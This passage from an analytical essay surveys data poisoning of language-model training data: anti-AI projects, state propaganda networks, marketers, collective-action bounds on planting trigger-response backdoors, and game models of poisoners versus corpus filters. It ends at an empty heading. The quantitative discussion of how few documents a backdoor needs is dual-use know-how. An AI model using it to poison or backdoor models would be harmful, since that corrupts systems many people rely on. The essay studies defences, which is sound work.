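| Poisoner | Aim | What might make them stop |
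|---|---|---|
| Rights holders | Keep their work out of training, or get paid for it | Opt-outs that work, or licences |
| Owners of overloaded websites | Fewer visits from crawlers | Crawlers that obey robots.txt |
| Opponents of AI | Worse models and slower progress | An end to AI development, or proof that poisoning achieves nothing |
| Propagandists | Chatbots that repeat their narratives | Loss of funding, or proof that it achieves nothing |
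| Marketers | Chatbots that recommend their products | A cheaper way to get customers |

These groups overlap. An illustrator may want payment and also wish that image generators didn't exist.

### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain oppose machine intelligence itself, so a licence wouldn't satisfy them. When they launched the project in early January 2026, they said they agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity. "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," they wrote, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. A member told *The Register* that nobody could stop a technology that had already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". The same anonymous source said that the members work for major US AI companies, but there is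 only this person's word for it.

Website owners who join the project pass crawlers' requests to its server, which supplies the faulty text and code. The developer opened a Reddit community in February 2026 to promote the service. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer had written 53.6% of the community's posts with a known author and 22.9% of its comments. Claims that the poison works appeared in 39.5% of the threads, and expressions of doubt appeared in 16.3%.

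Central control lets the developer adapt the project quickly. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without the owners doing anything. Central control also makes the project fragile, because every site would stop supplying fresh poison if the developer lost interest or the server went offline.

The website owners may not share the developer's aims. An owner angry about scraping might use Poison Fountain simply because it is available, and might stop if crawlers respected robots.txt. Nobody seems to have surveyed these owners.

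### What people discuss on Reddit

The best evidence about the wider movement also comes from Zhang and colleagues, who collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, from November 2022 to June 2026. Four were general AI forums. The other 21, which the researchers call polarised, existed to oppose AI, defend it or argue about it. The researchers searched for the names of known tools and tactics, then used a language model to pick out posts that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete step against AI.

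They call each such post an "action" and found 3,312 of them, including 1,678 in the polarised communities. In those communities, 936 actions (55.8%) concerned crawling or training data, and most of these were about image cloaks. Only 151 of all 3,312 actions (4.6%) involved data poisoning.

The poisoning share would be higher under a broader definition, because the researchers counted most posts about Nightshade as cloaking. They recorded 465 mentions of Nightshade, and counting them all as poisoning could raise the share to as much as 19%.

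Reddit posts are weak evidence that anyone has deployed these tools. In anti-AI communities, 58.8% of posts about cloaks, poisoning and tarpits only discussed them, while 30.7% encouraged people to use them. In 57 of 465 whole threads about nine tools, someone claimed to have deployed one. These counts also exclude anyone who used a tool without mentioning it on Reddit. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, though a download doesn't show that anyone published a poisoned picture.

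Zhang and colleagues found that people who discussed actions were less likely than others to post toxic content, after adjusting for how often and where people posted. The people who post about these tools therefore don't seem to be the angriest members of their communities.

### The Pravda network

In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a coordinated network of more than 190 websites publishing pro-Russian propaganda in several languages. The network, usually called Pravda, published about 3.6 million articles that year. Some researchers believe its main target is language models rather than human readers, and call this tactic "LLM grooming".

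There is some evidence that Russian propagandists have this aim. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes leaked documents about another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. The documents set out a plan to create tens of thousands of cloned websites, partly to influence language models.

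It is much less clear whether the tactic works. In March 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

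Nearly all those citations came in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories and had not been covered by mainstream news. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, which are subjects where a search finds few reliable sources. But a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can invent a story precisely because nobody else has written about it.

The choice of questions probably explains most of the disagreement between audits. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), and found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Hovhannisyan and colleagues tested seven narratives about Armenia. The chatbot produced propaganda 7.2% of the time when they asked neutral questions, and 53.3% of the time when they asked it to play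 a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue for the narrative.

The largest audit is the best guide to what ordinary users see. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports on nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions. Even when the questions were about Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with them, and the rate was lower for general questions about Ukraine.

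### Search or training

These audits provide little evidence about poisoned training data, because they tested finished chatbots, many of which search the web. A chatbot's link to a Pravda article normally comes from a live search. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to turn search off and compare models trained before and after the network grew.

Search can expose people to a lot of propaganda without a covert network. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers and 4.0% of Latvian-language ones. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate didn't rise before the election,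 so the researchers attribute this exposure more to how assistants choose sources than to a coordinated campaign.

The strongest evidence that government messages can reach a model through training comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages from state-coordinated news. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

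They then trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further on different kinds of Chinese text. After 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had the same effect, but less strongly. The same articles would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary pretraining, because this model had seen little Chinese before and the articles were concentrated at the end of its training.

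Most of this text probably isn't poison as defined here. The Chinese government scripts news to influence people, and Waight and colleagues believe its effect on language models has so far been unintentional. But the result suggests that a government could influence models this way on purpose.

A corpus builder can't solve the problem just by blocking known propaganda sites. The pipeline in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, excludes the Pravda network's domains and other sites under EU sanctions. That should remove the network's own pages, but not copies on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news domains. *SWARM* (2026), a study of 2,183 search results in nine languages, found that a blocklist missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too.

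Propagandists probably have their best chance in languages with little other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in a large public training dataset. These figures include independent public broadcasters as well as government-controlled outlets.

### Commercial seeding

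Marketers may outnumber propagandists, but there seem to be no comparable audits of their effect on training data. The hot-dog article that Schneier discussed worked through live search rather than training data, and the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in an experiment mostly faded in later training.

Opt-outs don't matter to marketers, who want their pages included in training data. Chatbots could offer them a cheaper way to reach customers, such as advertising, but that seems unlikely to end the poisoning. Search engines have sold advertisements for decades, and companies still try to manipulate the unpaid results.

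### How a small group can steer a model

People who agree on a pattern to add to their data can influence a model far more than the same number acting separately. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, sets out the theory for people who supply data to a company, such as freelancers who upload their CVs to a job site. Group members add the same signal, such as an unusual character, to their own data and pair it with the response they want the model to learn. They can later get that response by adding the signal to a new input.

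The theory gives a lower bound on the group's success, which means that the group will do at least this well if the assumptions hold. *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the bound to two groups. With one group and a perfect learner, it becomes

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

- S is the group's success, the share of inputs that get the response the group wants once someone adds the signal.
- α is the group's share of the training data.
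- ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal.
- Δ is how strongly everyone else's data favours a different response when the signal appears. It is 1 if other people always pair the signal with the same rival response, and 0 if the group's response is already as common as any other.

The reasoning is simple. For each input containing the signal, a perfect learner chooses the response that is most common in the data. The group therefore succeeds if it supplies more examples of that input than the rival response's lead in everyone else's data. Added up over all inputs with the signal, the share on which the group can fail is at most

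Δ × (other people's documents containing the signal) / (the group's documents).

Suppose a training set has one million documents, and a group supplies 1,000 of them, so that α is 0.1%. The signal is a rare phrase that appears in one in 100,000 of the other documents, or about ten in all. In the worst case, where Δ is 1, the bound is

S ≥ 1 − (0.999 / 0.001) × 0.00001 × 1 ≈ 0.99.

The group is therefore guaranteed at least 99% success, because the phrase appears in its 1,000 documents and only ten others. If the phrase appeared in 1% of the other documents, or almost 10,000, the lower bound on the group's success would be about −9, so it would have no guarantee.

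The group size needed for a given level of success follows from rearranging the formula:

α = ξΔ / (ξΔ + 1 − S)

For 90% success in the worst case, this gives:

| How often other people's data contains the signal | Share of the data the group needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 documents | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 documents | 1% |
| 1 in 10 documents | 50% |
| Every document | 91% |

A group that wants to change a model's response to everything, rather than to one rare signal, would therefore need most of the data to be sure of success. This applies to Poison Fountain, because its scattered errors have no shared signal. A smaller group might still do some damage, since the theory only covers when success is guaranteed.

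### Rival groups and imperfect coordination

Several groups may try to influence the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) shows that each group's guaranteed success depends on its size, the rarity of its signal and how often other groups use that signal too. For two groups and a perfect learner, the bound in *Sync or Sink* becomes

S₁ ≥ 1 − (α₂ / α₁) × P₂ × Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂) / α₁) × ξ × Δ

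Here α₁ and α₂ are the two groups' shares of the data. P₂ is the share of the second group's documents that contain the first group's signal, and Δ₂ is how strongly those documents favour a different response. If the groups use different rare signals, P₂ is close to zero and they barely affect each other. If two equally large groups pair the same signal with opposite responses, the new term can reach 1, leaving neither group with any guarantee.

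The same formula can describe a group in which some members make mistakes, with those members treated as the second group. Suppose a fifth of the group in the earlier example add the right signal but all pair it with the same wrong response. Then α₁ is 0.08%, α₂ is 0.02%, and guaranteed success falls from 99% to about 74%. If those members misspell the signal instead, guaranteed success stays near 99%, because their documents don't contradict the others.

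Poison Fountain avoids such mistakes by having one server generate everything. A group of independent volunteers would have to share clear instructions, which a corpus builder could also read and use to filter out the signal.

A company can also weaken collective action by training with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one document can affect the model. It usually works by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. Rushabh Solanki and colleagues found in *Crowding Out the Noise* (2025) that this makes it harder for a group to steer a model. In the strictest version, k documents can multiply the probability of any training result by at most

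e^(kλ),

where a smaller λ means stronger privacy. If λ is 0.01, ten documents can raise the probability of a chosen result by a factor of no more than 1.1, but 250 documents could raise it by a factor of 12. The protection therefore weakens quickly as a group grows. It also makes it harder for a model to learn a rare fact from a few honest pages.

### Where the theory fails for language models

The theory's bound depends on the number of documents the group supplies relative to other documents containing the signal, so the size of the whole training set doesn't matter. Souly and colleagues found much the same in large language models for backdoors with rare triggers.

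But the theory also implies that a single document would be enough if nobody else used the signal, whereas 100 documents failed in those experiments. The bound assumes a learner that draws the best possible conclusion from all its data. Real models need many examples to learn a pattern, and may lose it during later training. *Sync or Sink* allows for an imperfect learner, but its extra term also shrinks to zero when nobody else uses the signal, so it doesn't account for the minimum number of documents that real models need.

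Other assumptions fail too:

- The group is supposed to know its share of the data. On the web, many of its documents never reach the training set, and outsiders can't find out how many did.
- Each input is supposed to have one response from a fixed list, such as a job category. A chatbot can answer in countless ways, so a group may change its wording without changing its advice.
- The members are supposed to be able to add the signal when they use the model. This suits freelancers who want better treatment from a job site. It doesn't help protesters who want to affect other people's conversations, in which the signal won't appear.
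- The company is supposed to train on whatever it receives. A real corpus builder can change its filters once it learns of the campaign.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calculates how many samples each of two partly conflicting groups needs before it can be sure of a given level of success. This may help groups on a job site or a shopping platform, but it doesn't remove the difficulties above.

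### Whether failed consent causes poisoning

The failure of consent explains some poisoning, but probably not most of it. This explanation is strongest for artists who use Nightshade to make unlicensed training more expensive, and for website owners whose tarpits catch only crawlers that ignore robots.txt. The timing also fits, since website restrictions rose sharply in 2023, before Nightshade was released in January 2024 and the tarpit Nepenthes a year later. But AI-generated pictures and fears about jobs spread during the same years, and could have caused both the restrictions and the poisoning.

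Very few people who refuse AI crawlers seem to turn to poisoning, even though their refusals might fail. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers. In the Reddit posts they studied, Zhang and colleagues found only eight public websites identified as serving poison or tarpit pages. There are certainly others that nobody has mentioned on Reddit, but it would take more than 10,000 to match even 1% of those customers.

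In the Reddit data, communities that directed more of their hostility at AI systems and companies discussed cloaks, poisoning and tarpits less often than other communities did. If anger at companies for ignoring refusals were the main cause, as the consent explanation holds, one might expect the opposite. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only 15 communities, some of which exist mainly to mock AI-generated pictures.

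Propaganda and marketing are stronger evidence against the claim, because neither depends on consent. They may also account for far more text. The Pravda network published millions of articles in a year, while Zhang and colleagues confirmed 564 poison and tarpit documents in Common Crawl. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody has counted how many Pravda articles Common Crawl saved.

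Respecting publishers' consent may help propagandists, because if reliable publishers opt out and propagandists don't, the training data contains fewer reliable pages to counter each planted claim. In the English web data that Li and colleagues examined, the share of state-media pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after late 2024, when the number of pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold. The researchers attribute this to publishers opting out of crawlers, which controlled outlets did far less. The exact figures depend on how outlets such as Voice of America are classified, and state media made up only 0.19% of all pages in 2025.

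The available data can't show whether people tried opting out before they turned to poison. The Reddit study found nearly all the posts about cloaks and tarpits but only about 9% of those about opting out, because opt-out posts often don't name a tool. A survey could ask the people who run these tools what they tried first and what would make them stop, although some might not answer honestly.

The new shared opt-out offers a better test. Researchers could record which websites run tarpits or use Poison Fountain before Microsoft and Google begin to follow the signal in 2027, then check again a year later. They would need a comparison group, because poisoning might rise or fall for other reasons. For example, they could compare websites that get most of their AI crawler traffic from the four participating companies with similar websites crawled mostly by Meta, Amazon or Alibaba.

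Suppose the share of websites with tarpits fell from 4% to 1% in the first group and from 4% to 3% in the second. The estimated effect of the opt-out would be the difference between the two falls, or two percentage points. Because the signal restricts training but doesn't stop crawlers from visiting, this result would suggest that owners cared about consent and not only about the load on their servers. If tarpits stayed equally common in both groups, owners would more likely be using them because of the load, distrust of the companies' promises or opposition to AI itself.

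## Game models of poisoners and filters

A better opt-out may persuade some website owners to stop poisoning their pages. The remaining poisoners' choices will depend partly on how strictly corpus builders filter, and how strictly builders filter depends on how much poison they expect. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

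Over a wide range of costs, no pairing of a fixed filter with a fixed attack is an equilibrium. Both sides have to vary what they do, and simple models of how people learn predict that poisoning and filtering will rise and fall in turn.

### Why a fixed filter and a fixed attack can't last

*Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) models a simple filter. It treats the training examples as points scattered around a centre. The poisoner adds harmful examples, which do more damage the further they are from the centre. The builder picks a radius and deletes everything outside it. A smaller radius limits the damage poison can do but deletes more good data. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

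The proof follows each side's best reply to the other:

1. Suppose the builder always uses the same radius. The poisoner's best reply is to put all the poison just inside it, where it survives and does the most damage.
2. The builder's best reply is to shrink the radius slightly, which removes all the poison and very little good data.
3. The poisoner moves the poison inside the new radius, and the builder shrinks it again.
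4. Eventually, shrinking the radius further would cost more in good data than it saved. The existing filter isn't catching any poison either, so the builder's best reply is to stop filtering.
5. The poisoner moves the poison back to the outer edge, and the builder has a reason to start filtering again.

Except in one rare case, one side always wants to change its choice, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The exception occurs when poison becomes useless to the poisoner at exactly the radius where filtering stops being worthwhile for the builder, which is why Ou and Samavi call a fixed equilibrium "very unlikely" rather than impossible.

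They also proved that the game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises between its options and neither gains by changing its odds. The builder switches between several radii, with odds that make each of them an equally good place for the poisoner to aim. If E(r) is the damage that poison at radius r does when it survives, then

E(r) × P(the builder's radius is at least r)

must be the same for every radius the builder uses. Suppose poison just inside a loose filter does 10 units of damage, and poison just inside a tight filter does 5. The inner poison always survives, but the outer poison survives only when the builder uses the loose filter. The builder should therefore use the loose filter half the time, because 10 × 0.5 = 5.

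Ou and Samavi tested this on a spam classifier, using a dataset of 4,601 emails and a simulated poisoner who controlled 20% of the training data. Their builder chose between two filters with nearly equal odds, one that removed 5.8% of the data and one that removed 15.7%. This made the classifier 85.6% accurate, which was better than any single filter they tried. Mixing three filters raised accuracy to 86.1%, and adding more made little difference.

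The improvement depends on the poisoner not knowing which radius the builder will use each time. The poisoner knew the exact radius in the tests of single filters, but could know only the possible radii in the tests of mixtures.

### A worked example

A simpler game with invented numbers shows what determines the odds. A poisoner decides whether to publish a batch of poisoned data, and a builder decides whether to run a strict filter.

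- The poisoner gains b = 10 if the poison gets through, and pays c = 4 to publish it.
- The filter catches a share s = 0.8 of the poison and costs the builder f = 1, including the good pages it discards.
- Poison that gets through costs the builder d = 20.

The average results are:

| | Poison published | No poison |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter on | Poisoner loses 2, builder loses 5 | Poisoner gets 0, builder loses 1 |
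| Strict filter off | Poisoner gains 6, builder loses 20 | Poisoner gets 0, builder loses 0 |

The best responses form a cycle, as they did with the radii. If the builder never filters, the poisoner should publish, and if the poisoner always publishes, the builder should filter. Constant filtering makes poisoning not worthwhile, but once the poisoning stops, the builder can save money by turning the filter off.

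In the mixed equilibrium, the builder runs the filter with a probability q that leaves the poisoner indifferent between publishing and doing nothing:

b(1 − qs) − c = 0, so q = (1 − c/b) / s = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The poisoner publishes with a probability p that leaves the builder indifferent between filtering and not filtering:

f + p(1 − s)d = pd, so p = f / (sd) = 1 / 16 = 0.0625.

These probabilities can also describe groups, with three-quarters of builders running the strict filter and one in 16 potential poisoners publishing. Poison gets through 2.5% of the time, and the builder loses an average of 1.25 from filtering and damage.

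Changing one number at a time produces some odd results:

| Change | Filter runs | Poison published | Poison gets through | Builder's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6.25% | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| Filtering costs half as much (f = 0.5) | 75% | 3.1% | 1.25% | 0.63 |
| Poisoning costs more (c = 6) | 50% | 6.25% | 3.75% | 1.25 |
| Poison does twice the damage (d = 40) | 75% | 3.1% | 1.25% | 1.25 |

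Each side randomises just enough to keep the other indifferent between its options, so how often a side poisons or filters depends only on the other side's costs and gains and on the filter's accuracy. Lowering the cost of filtering therefore reduces poisoning. Raising the cost of publishing poison does not reduce it, because builders respond by filtering less, and more poison then gets through.

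Economists know this result from the inspection game, a model of police and offenders. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the game's central paradox, that harsher penalties change how often the police inspect but not how often people offend. By the same logic, stricter moderation of comment sections or legal penalties for poisoning might mainly let builders filter less. These measures would end poisoning only if they outweighed the poisoner's gain.

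### When each outcome occurs

The two sides randomize their choices only when the costs fall within certain limits. Outside those limits, at least one side has a choice that is best whatever the other does.

| Condition | Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| c > b | No poison and no strict filter | c above 10 |
| c < b(1 − s) and f < sd | Constant poisoning and constant filtering | c below 2 |
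| c < b and f > sd | Constant poisoning and no strict filter | f above 16 |
| b(1 − s) < c < b and f < sd | Both sides mix | c between 2 and 10, f below 16 |

In the first case, poisoning costs more than it could earn. In the second, poisoning is worthwhile even against a filter that is always on. Dividing both sides of c < b(1 − s) by 1 − s gives c/(1 − s) < b, which means that the benefit still exceeds the cost when the poisoner adds enough documents to make up for those the filter removes. In the third, the filter costs more than the damage it prevents, so the builder accepts the poison.

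In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) found the same four outcomes and equivalent formulas in a game about cars that jointly train a model to detect false safety messages. They measured how well their attack worked with and without a defence, but treated each side's costs as unknowns. This makes it easier to calculate the boundaries between the outcomes than to place a real contest within them.

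The number of poisoned documents an attack needs still gives some idea of which outcome to expect. Degrading a large model's general quality would take millions of documents, so the cost probably exceeds the gain for almost everyone, and such attacks should be rare even without strict filters. A simple backdoor may need only 250 documents in the training set. Even if a filter caught 99% of the poisoned documents, the attack would still be worthwhile for anyone who valued success at more than 100 times the cost of publishing one batch. This suggests that anyone with a serious use for a backdoor would poison constantly. Attempts to change a model's beliefs could fall anywhere in the table, because changing its beliefs about an obscure product takes far fewer documents than changing them about a famous one.

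### Announcing the filter in advance

So far, both sides have chosen without seeing the other's choice. The builder can do better by commitment, which means fixing a policy and showing it to the other side before that side chooses.

Suppose the builder in the example announces that it will run the strict filter 76% of the time, and the poisoner believes this. The poisoner's average gain from publishing is then 10 × (1 − 0.76 × 0.8) = 3.92, slightly less than the cost of 4, so it does not publish. The builder's only cost is filtering, at 0.76. As the announced share falls towards 75%, the builder's cost approaches 0.75, compared with 1.25 in the mixed equilibrium.

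In general, commitment cuts the builder's cost from f/s to just above

(f/s) × (1 − c/b).

A builder who commits to a level of filtering benefits when poisoning becomes more expensive, because less filtering is then enough to deter it. But commitment can't deter a poisoner who profits even when the builder always filters.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before replying. Inspection theory has long had a version of this idea. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and sticking to it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applies the same order of moves to email. In its model, a provider chooses a spam filter, and spammers then adapt their messages to it.

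They argue that a provider might do badly by playing its part of a Nash equilibrium instead, because the spammer may not play the matching strategy, the game may have several equilibria, or the spammer may be able to test messages against the filter. Poisoners can already test pages against the public curation pipelines.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old emails each and tested them on later mail from four collections. In paired comparisons, their best first-mover filter did significantly better than a standard one 57 times and significantly worse 5 times. Against a filter built on the Nash equilibrium, it did better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. Anticipating the spammer improved filtering much more than assuming that the spammer moved second.

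*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reverses the order, so the poisoner chooses the harmful examples first and the model then learns from them as well as it can. This matches the usual sequence on the web, where a builder chooses its final filters after collecting the pages. Moving last helps a builder remove cloaks from pictures it already has, but to deter poisoners it has to commit to some of its choices before they publish.

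That is hard to reconcile with the secrecy of real pipelines. A company that described its filter in detail would help poisoners design data to evade it, as Koh and colleagues did with known detectors. If publishing the details cut the filter's catch rate in the example from 80% to 50%, poisoners would gain from attacking even against constant filtering, and the builder's cost would rise to 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, far more than under secrecy.

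Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured a similar disadvantage of disclosure for altered images that fool trained classifiers. They compared defenders who reveal whether a model has special protection with defenders who keep it secret. Revealing it helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but by no more than about one percentage point of accuracy.

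Their transparent defender had to pick one option and stick to it. A defender could instead choose at random and reveal only the odds. In a game like theirs, where one side's loss is always the other's gain, a defender who used the equilibrium odds would lose nothing by revealing them, because those odds are chosen to work best against an opponent who knows them. A corpus builder could similarly announce how much of its data goes through a strict check without explaining how the check works or which pages it will cover. An open project could publish its code and keep only the random selection secret until the dataset is finished.

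The announcement also has to be believable. Once poisoners stay away, the filter catches nothing, and a company could save money by quietly turning it off. Poisoners who suspect this have no reason to stay away. Without an outside check on the company, the two sides are probably playing the original game again.

### Games that continue for many rounds

Poisoners and builders compete again with each new crawl, so each side can learn from earlier rounds. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) simulated this kind of contest between a spammer and an email filter in one of the earliest game models of machine learning.

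The filters classified each email by its words, and the spammer could add up to 20 words to make a message look innocent. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails before the spammer added words and all 481 afterward. A filter designed to account for such additions missed only 93.

The researchers then let both sides keep adapting, and the contest never reached an equilibrium. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. When the spammer added innocent-looking words, the filter learned to associate them with spam, so the spammer switched to others. The first words then appeared in less spam, so they looked innocent again, and the spammer used them again two rounds later.

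Long contests could also encourage restraint. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a collector who receives data in rounds and trims the extreme values from each. In a single round, each side does best by being aggressive, although both would be better off if neither were. Over an indefinite number of rounds, the collector can trim lightly while the data look acceptable and punish heavy poisoning with strict trimming. A poisoner who expects a long contest may then settle for less damage.

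Their condition for this depends on whether the collector notices heavy poisoning. Suppose the poisoner values each round at w times the one before, and the collector fails to notice a heavily poisoned round with probability m. Restraint pays only if it preserves more than this share of the poisoner's gain per round:

(1 − w) / (1 − wm)

If w is 0.9 and the collector misses half of the heavily poisoned rounds, a poisoner does better by holding back when that preserves more than 18% of the gain from heavy poisoning. If the collector misses 99% of those rounds, the threshold rises to 92%. Corpus builders seldom know that anyone has poisoned their data, so they are unlikely to secure this kind of truce. They would also need every poisoner to take part, but Fu and colleagues treat all the attackers as a single coordinated group.

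Fu and colleagues also tested a more forgiving strategy, in which the collector responds to heavy poisoning by trimming somewhat more in the next round. They prove that both sides' results then oscillate indefinitely. However, the proof uses the equations for two weights joined by a spring, so the oscillation comes from that assumption rather than from evidence about poisoners. Under the adjustment rules they simulated, both sides eventually settle into their final positions.

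### Why poisoning and filtering may rise and fall in turn

A mixed equilibrium gives the odds at which neither side would want to change, but it doesn't show that real people would ever arrive at those odds. Evolutionary game theory replaces perfectly rational players with large groups of people who copy whatever has recently worked for others. The usual formulas for this are the replicator equations. In the worked example, if p is the share of potential poisoners who publish and q is the share of builders who filter, they are

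dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [b(1 − qs) − c]

dq/dt = q(1 − q) × [psd − f].

Poisoning grows whenever it pays more than doing nothing, and filtering grows whenever it prevents more damage than it costs. Both stand still at the mixed equilibrium, but a contest that starts anywhere else circles around it. To prove this, consider the quantity

V = (b − c) ln q + (c − b(1 − s)) ln(1 − q) + f ln p + (sd − f) ln(1 − p).

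Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives zero, so V never changes. In the mixed case, all four coefficients are positive, and V has a single peak at the equilibrium. The contest therefore circles the equilibrium without converging to it.

Suppose a fashion for poisoning pushes the share of active poisoners in the example up to 20% while 75% of builders are filtering. The contest then repeats this sequence:

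| Stage | Poisoners active | Builders filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning peaks | 20% | 75% and rising |
| Filtering peaks | 6.25% and falling | 93% |
| Poisoning reaches its low | 0.8% | 75% and falling |
| Filtering reaches its low | 6.25% and rising | 48% |

A survey taken at the third stage would find almost no poisoning, and its readers might conclude that filters had solved the problem. Andreozzi (2002), in *Oscillations in the Enforcement of Law*, proved that in the inspection game the average rate of offending over time still equals the Nash value. Poisoning in the example would likewise average 6.25%, although it might seldom be at that level.

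Small changes to the model can replace its perfect cycle with a different outcome. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated groups of limited size, in which luck affects who copies whom. Chance eventually broke the cycle, and everyone ended up making the same choice. In these simulations, high penalties did reduce crime, because they made crime more likely to die out. But people in this model can only copy one another, so a choice that disappears never comes back, whereas on the web a newcomer can revive an old form of poison at any time.

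*Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance* (2018) models polluting firms and auditors who may neglect their work. When any firm could meet any auditor, pollution kept rising and falling. When firms and auditors dealt only with their neighbours in a network, some inspection costs led to lasting compliance. The first version is probably closer to data poisoning, because corpus builders copy one another's methods and much poison can reach all of them.

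### What happened with spam

Email spam is the nearest thing to a long-running test of these models. The security company Kaspersky has published estimates of its share of all email for many years:

| Year | Share of email that was spam |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 85% |
| 2013 | 70% |
| 2017 | 57% |
| 2021 | 46% |
| 2024 | 47% |

Spam's share of email fell by almost half over twelve years and then levelled off. Part of the fall may come from growth in legitimate email, and other companies' estimates differ. Still, the figures look much more like a slow decline to a steady level than a repeating cycle.

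Spam survived even though filters became extremely good. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the messages in an average Gmail inbox. Sending email costs so little that a spammer can profit from a tiny rate of success. In 2008, Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a spam network and tracked a campaign of about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, and their orders came to about $2,700, so the campaign could profit only if each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. Spam is therefore a case of constant poisoning and constant filtering, with a very high s and an even more extreme ratio of b to c.

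Sudden changes in spammers' costs had large but temporary effects. In November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, an American hosting company whose servers controlled several large spam networks. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight but returned to its earlier level within about four months.

Spammers' tactics changed in cycles that the totals don't show. Dalvi and colleagues described spammers adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, then finding new tricks once filters caught up. A corpus builder should probably expect the same pattern, with the total amount of poison staying fairly steady while its form changes often.

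Search spam is a closer comparison, because people write spam pages to influence an automated system. Google reported finding more than 25 billion spam pages a day in 2019 and 40 billion a day in 2020. It also said that over 99% of visits from its results led to spam-free pages. Those figures suggest that the supply of spam grew but filters mostly contained it.

Independent research is less reassuring about pages that are merely low-quality. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on several search engines for a year. Changes to the ranking rules reduced spam, but often only briefly. Marketers' pages are hard to separate from honest reviews for the same reason that belief manipulation is hard to filter.

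Both comparisons probably make the builder's task look easier than it is. Email users report spam within minutes, and a search engine can remove a bad page the same day, so users benefit as soon as the next message or search. A corpus builder gets no such reports about individual training documents, and a finished model keeps what it learned from them.

### Where the models break down

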